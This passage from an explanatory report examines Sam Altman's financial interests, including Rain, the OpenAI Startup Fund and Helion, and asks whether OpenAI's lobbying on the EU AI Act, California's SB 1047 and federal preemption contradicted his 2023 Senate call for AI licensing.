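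Marcus had a stronger case when he complained about the impression of selflessness. A person can benefit greatly from running a company without owning shares in it. At the Bloomberg conference that Robison covered, Altman himself said he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from OpenAI, including impact and interesting conversations. Graham had told *The New York Times* that Altman would do work that did not make him richer because he probably had enough money already and because "he likes power". A senator wondering whether to trust Altman's advice on regulation had reason to care about power as well as shares.

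### Rain and the OpenAI Startup Fund

Marcus had begun looking into Altman's finances because of a $51 million deal to buy chips from Rain, a start-up in which Altman had invested. Marcus wrote that Altman should have told the Senate about the deal too if he was already working on it in May 2023.

According to *Wired*, OpenAI signed the agreement in 2019, before the hearing. It was a non-binding letter of intent to buy Rain's chips once they became available, and Rain told investors that Altman had personally invested more than $1 million. OpenAI was therefore not obliged to spend the $51 million, and only part of any profit would have reached Altman. His stake in Rain was also not equity in OpenAI, so it does not make his answer to Kennedy false. But he led a company that planned to buy from a business he partly owned, which is evidence of a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's directors were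 the people who most needed to know about it.

The directors had a similar complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Rude Vulture quotes a deposition from Musk's lawsuit about how they learned who owned it. Entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering had asked D'Angelo about possible conflicts of interest, and he then asked his fellow directors some questions. The witness testified that the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund.

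Owning a fund in this sense means controlling the legal entity that manages it. The profits can go to the fund's investors, and the owner shares in them only if he has also invested or takes a cut of the gains. OpenAI's fund held outside money, including an investment from the University of Michigan's endowment (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund, and it moved control to someone else in 2024. If that account is right, Altman did not profit from the fund, but the directors still had good reason to object that they had not known who controlled a fund with OpenAI's name on it. The fund bought stakes in other companies, so it has little bearing on what Altman told Kennedy.

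### Scrutiny in 2026

At the trial, Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported. Some coverage exaggerated the reversal. Tech Brew wrote that he had testified that he had no equity stake "when, it now appears, he did", which blurs the difference between direct equity and an interest through a fund. His lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

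Molo attacked Altman's credibility using the Senate answer and testimony from former colleagues who said Altman had misled them. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed its charitable mission, so a verdict for either side would not have settled whether Altman misled Congress. No court, prosecutor or congressional committee is known to have found his 2023 testimony false.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) had opened a separate inquiry four days before Altman took the stand. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote to him on 8 May about possible conflicts of interest and asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for the company's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. Comer was mainly interested in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. Citing news reports, he wrote that Altman had proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500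 million into Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. OpenAI did not make the investment, though it agreed to buy power from Helion. Comer did not mention the Senate testimony, Y Combinator or Rain.

Helion matters far more to Altman's finances than any plausible version of the Y Combinator stake did in 2023. According to GeekWire, he confirmed at the trial that he owned about a third of the company, a holding worth some $1.65 billion in late 2025. At the valuation in the proposed deal, his share would have been worth more than $11 billion on paper. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman testified he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. Recusal would keep him out of the final decision, but OpenAI's staff would still know that their chief executive owned a large part of the other company. Some employees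 reportedly avoided an internal channel about the Helion proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

A stock market listing could bring more of Altman's interests into public view. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for one (Fortune, 2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* explains that a confidential filing lets a company begin the process without immediately publishing its financial details. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out filing that year, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year* reports (Chen, 2026). Investors therefore still had no public prospectus showing what he owned.

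## Did OpenAI's conduct contradict Altman's call for regulation?

Marcus's other main charge is that Altman asked Congress to regulate AI while OpenAI worked to prevent it. He made this charge most fully in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025), a post published on the second anniversary of the hearing. He wrote that even as "Altman was telling Congress that he supported AI regulation," OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. He added that Altman had threatened to pull out of the EU, that OpenAI had pushed for exemptions from copyright, and that Altman was now resisting regulation altogether. Whether these actions contradict Altman's Senate testimony depends on exactly what he asked for.

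### What Altman asked for

Altman made three proposals to Senator Kennedy, just before their exchange about his pay. The first was a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". The second was that those standards include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. The third was that independent experts audit whether models met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

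Altman had already agreed with Senator Graham that tools like his should need a licence. "Yeah. We've been calling for this," he said in Hendrix's transcript. Montgomery, testifying for IBM, told Graham she did not think a new agency was necessary and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. Altman could have taken the same position, but he asked for much stricter regulation.

Altman's written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), was a little softer. He suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration might mean only telling the government that a model exists, whereas the government can refuse a licence. He also called for companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results.

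Altman limited his call for regulation at the time. He told the senators that existing models did not need a licensing agency and that he had in mind the more powerful systems on the way to AGI. He also said that new laws should leave room for small companies, researchers and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Six days later he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in an OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence*, that projects below a significant capability threshold should be free of licences and audits. Fortune reported on the day of the hearing that Altman and other technology executives welcomed some oversight but had warned against heavy-handed rules. He could therefore oppose many AI bills without contradicting himself, unless those bills set strong rules for the most powerful models.

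### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places strict duties, including traceability and human oversight, on those it calls "high risk". In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, a *TIME* article based on documents obtained from the European Commission, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had tried to keep its general-purpose systems out of that category. Three employees raised the issue with Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper in September. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways.

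In the white paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". It preferred to rely on another part of the Act, which required companies to label AI content. It also asked for exceptions for modest uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, and for permission to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

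The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI may have contributed to this, but Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, and the documents do not show whose arguments persuaded lawmakers. Parliament's text also put powerful "foundation models" in a separate category, with lighter duties for their developers. OpenAI told *TIME* that it supported that category.

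OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman testified, so Marcus's "even as" is imprecise about the timing. At the last meeting Perrigo describes, on 31 March 2023, OpenAI staff demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features, and the account of it includes no request to weaken the law. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that the draft law had changed a great deal since.

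The lobbying took place before the hearing, so Altman also can't explain it as something he learned afterwards. In 2022 OpenAI wanted regulators to concentrate on how customers used its models, a position closer to IBM's Senate testimony than to Altman's. He could fairly answer that GPT-3 was far too weak to need a licence under his own proposal, but the high-risk rules that OpenAI had objected to did not involve licences either. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, said the company boasted of its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed to "set that as a regulatory floor".

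The threat to leave Europe is the weakest item on Marcus's list. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the EU's AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In his anniversary post, Marcus mentioned the threat but not the retraction. The remark still shows that Altman was publicly pushing back against a specific law while touring the world to speak in favour of regulation in general.

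### California's SB 1047

Marcus's anniversary list omits California's SB 1047, a better test of whether OpenAI's conduct contradicted Altman's call for regulation. The bill, which the state legislature considered in 2024, covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, report serious incidents and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued them for violations. The bill was milder than Altman's own proposal in that it did not require a licence, and its thresholds exempted the small firms he had wanted to protect.

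OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also argued that the federal government should handle the gravest risks from AI because they concerned national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any particular provision. He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter but said it had not done so. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman in their own letter that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

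Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, since Altman had asked Congress for a national agency. But the federal measures OpenAI was backing were much less demanding. A few weeks earlier, it had endorsed a Senate bill to make the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body that companies worked with voluntarily, permanent in law. OpenAI was therefore opposing mandatory audits in California without backing an equally binding federal bill. Anthropic, which faced the same duties under SB 1047, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so at least one leading AI company evidently found its requirements acceptable.

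### Preemption and copyright in 2025

OpenAI became more explicit in March 2025, when it sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It complained of 781 AI bills in the states and asked for federal preemption, meaning national policy that would override state laws. In return, companies would work with the federal government on security, but again voluntarily, with no binding duties. Altman had asked Washington in 2023 to impose rules on companies like his, whereas OpenAI was now asking it for protection from state laws.

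In the same submission, OpenAI argued that training AI on copyrighted work is covered by fair use, a long-standing American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that losing this protection would give China the advantage. Altman defended this position in writing after his 2025 testimony. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether he wanted the United States to treat intellectual property more like China does, and he replied that the country should "stand by the existing American legal framework".

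Marcus contrasted this with Altman's statement in 2023 that creators "need to benefit from this technology". The two positions do conflict, but less sharply than Marcus suggested. Altman had not promised to pay for all training data, and OpenAI has since signed licensing deals with several large publishers. Marcus's phrase "exemption from copyright laws" also implies that training would otherwise break the law, which publishers and AI companies have been disputing in court. Copyright is also separate from the safety rules that Altman had proposed.

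### "Disastrous"

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after the first hearing, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, who opposed most AI regulation, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to the Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

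Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman might have answered differently if asked about a light licensing scheme for a handful of models. But he did not mention such a scheme, or that he had once proposed one. His 2023 plan was stricter on licensing than the EU's AI Act, which does not require developers of general-purpose models to get government approval before release.

Altman had also become less supportive of standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that publishes technical standards, to set them for AI. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He told Cruz he was nervous about standards "being set too early" and that industry should work them out before the government adopted them. In 2023 he had wanted experts from many organisations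 to develop the standards together and the government to make companies meet them.

Altman kept much of his earlier view on independent testing. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders, Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. He had earlier told Kennedy that he would require audits, but this time he did not suggest making them compulsory.

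The record does not support Marcus's claim that Altman was "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn". Altman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense. He asked for one "light touch" federal framework in place of fifty state ones. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said, "No. I think some policy is good." He then said that learning more about "how the world works" had made him more worried that policy could go too far.

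Marcus published his post eight days later. He wrote that the 2023 hearing had felt like the highlight of his life, partly because Altman had spoken up for regulation throughout. Now he asked whether Altman had meant any of it. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote. He now thought Altman was "phenomenal at reading the room" and told people what they wanted to hear.

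That description fits the two hearings well. In 2023 senators of both parties were ashamed of having failed to regulate social media, and Altman proposed a regulatory agency. The 2025 hearing was about beating China, as Fortune (2025) noted in fairness to him, and he talked about data centres and speed. But he would have sounded the same if he had honestly changed his mind, as much of Washington had.

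### From the hearing to late 2026

OpenAI was more accommodating towards some laws after that. In July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. In September Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, and OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards aligning state and federal rules. In December New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. OpenAI spoke well of it but repeated its call for a single national standard.

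These laws require less of OpenAI than SB 1047 would have. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and OpenAI already published its own safety framework. OpenAI's acceptance of these laws shows that it does not fight every rule, but it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a rule that could stop a release.

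Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against what it considers excessive AI regulation. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not OpenAI's policy, and they are even weaker evidence of what Altman believes. But one of the company's most senior leaders was paying to defeat the sponsor of a law that the company had praised.

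### Was Altman insincere, or did he change his mind?

If Altman never meant his proposals, he would have praised regulation in general while resisting specific rules, and he often did. The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's lobbying in 2022 and its letter against SB 1047. Altman's testimony at the 2023 hearing is harder to explain this way. Montgomery had shown that a company could reject a new agency and still appear responsible, so Altman did not need to propose one. However, the proposal carried little risk because Congress was unlikely to take it up soon, as Olson had noticed at the time.

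Altman himself told Schatz that he had changed his mind. The election of Donald Trump, who wanted fewer rules for AI, cannot fully explain this, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 months before he won. Altman had also said on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024 that he was very nervous about regulatory overreach, though he still wanted an international agency to test the most powerful systems. His views seem to have moved gradually, and in a direction that suited his business. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, published in the newsletter thezvi after the 2025 hearing, included the guess that he was "just doing his best to represent his business" and to fit the mood.

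Altman's defenders could instead say that he always wanted national rules for extremely powerful AI and few rules for anything else. That would explain a good deal, including the white paper on GPT-3 and the objection to fifty sets of state laws, but not why he called approval before release disastrous. OpenAI's models were much more capable in 2025 than in 2023, so by Altman's own reasoning the time for licences was nearer. He should have been asking for them more urgently, or at least have explained to Cruz why his threshold was still some way off.

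The most likely account combines the last two. Altman supported some rules and not others from the start, and between 2023 and 2025 he stopped supporting the one that would have constrained OpenAI most. Marcus is right that the two testimonies conflict, but as with the answer about equity, the conflict does not prove that Altman was deceiving anyone in 2023. Internal messages from that spring might settle whether he was, if they showed that OpenAI was either drafting a licensing law or counting on Congress never to pass one.

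Altman has since moved back towards restraint, at least in words. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the leading companies to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him, Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. In November Amodei went further, outlining a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. His proposal is similar in aim to the licensing agency Altman described to Kennedy. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", the danger Marcus had warned about in 2023. Altman's support for the September call does not commit him to Amodei's law. His position on a bill that could stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model would be much better evidence of what he wants than either of his Senate appearances.
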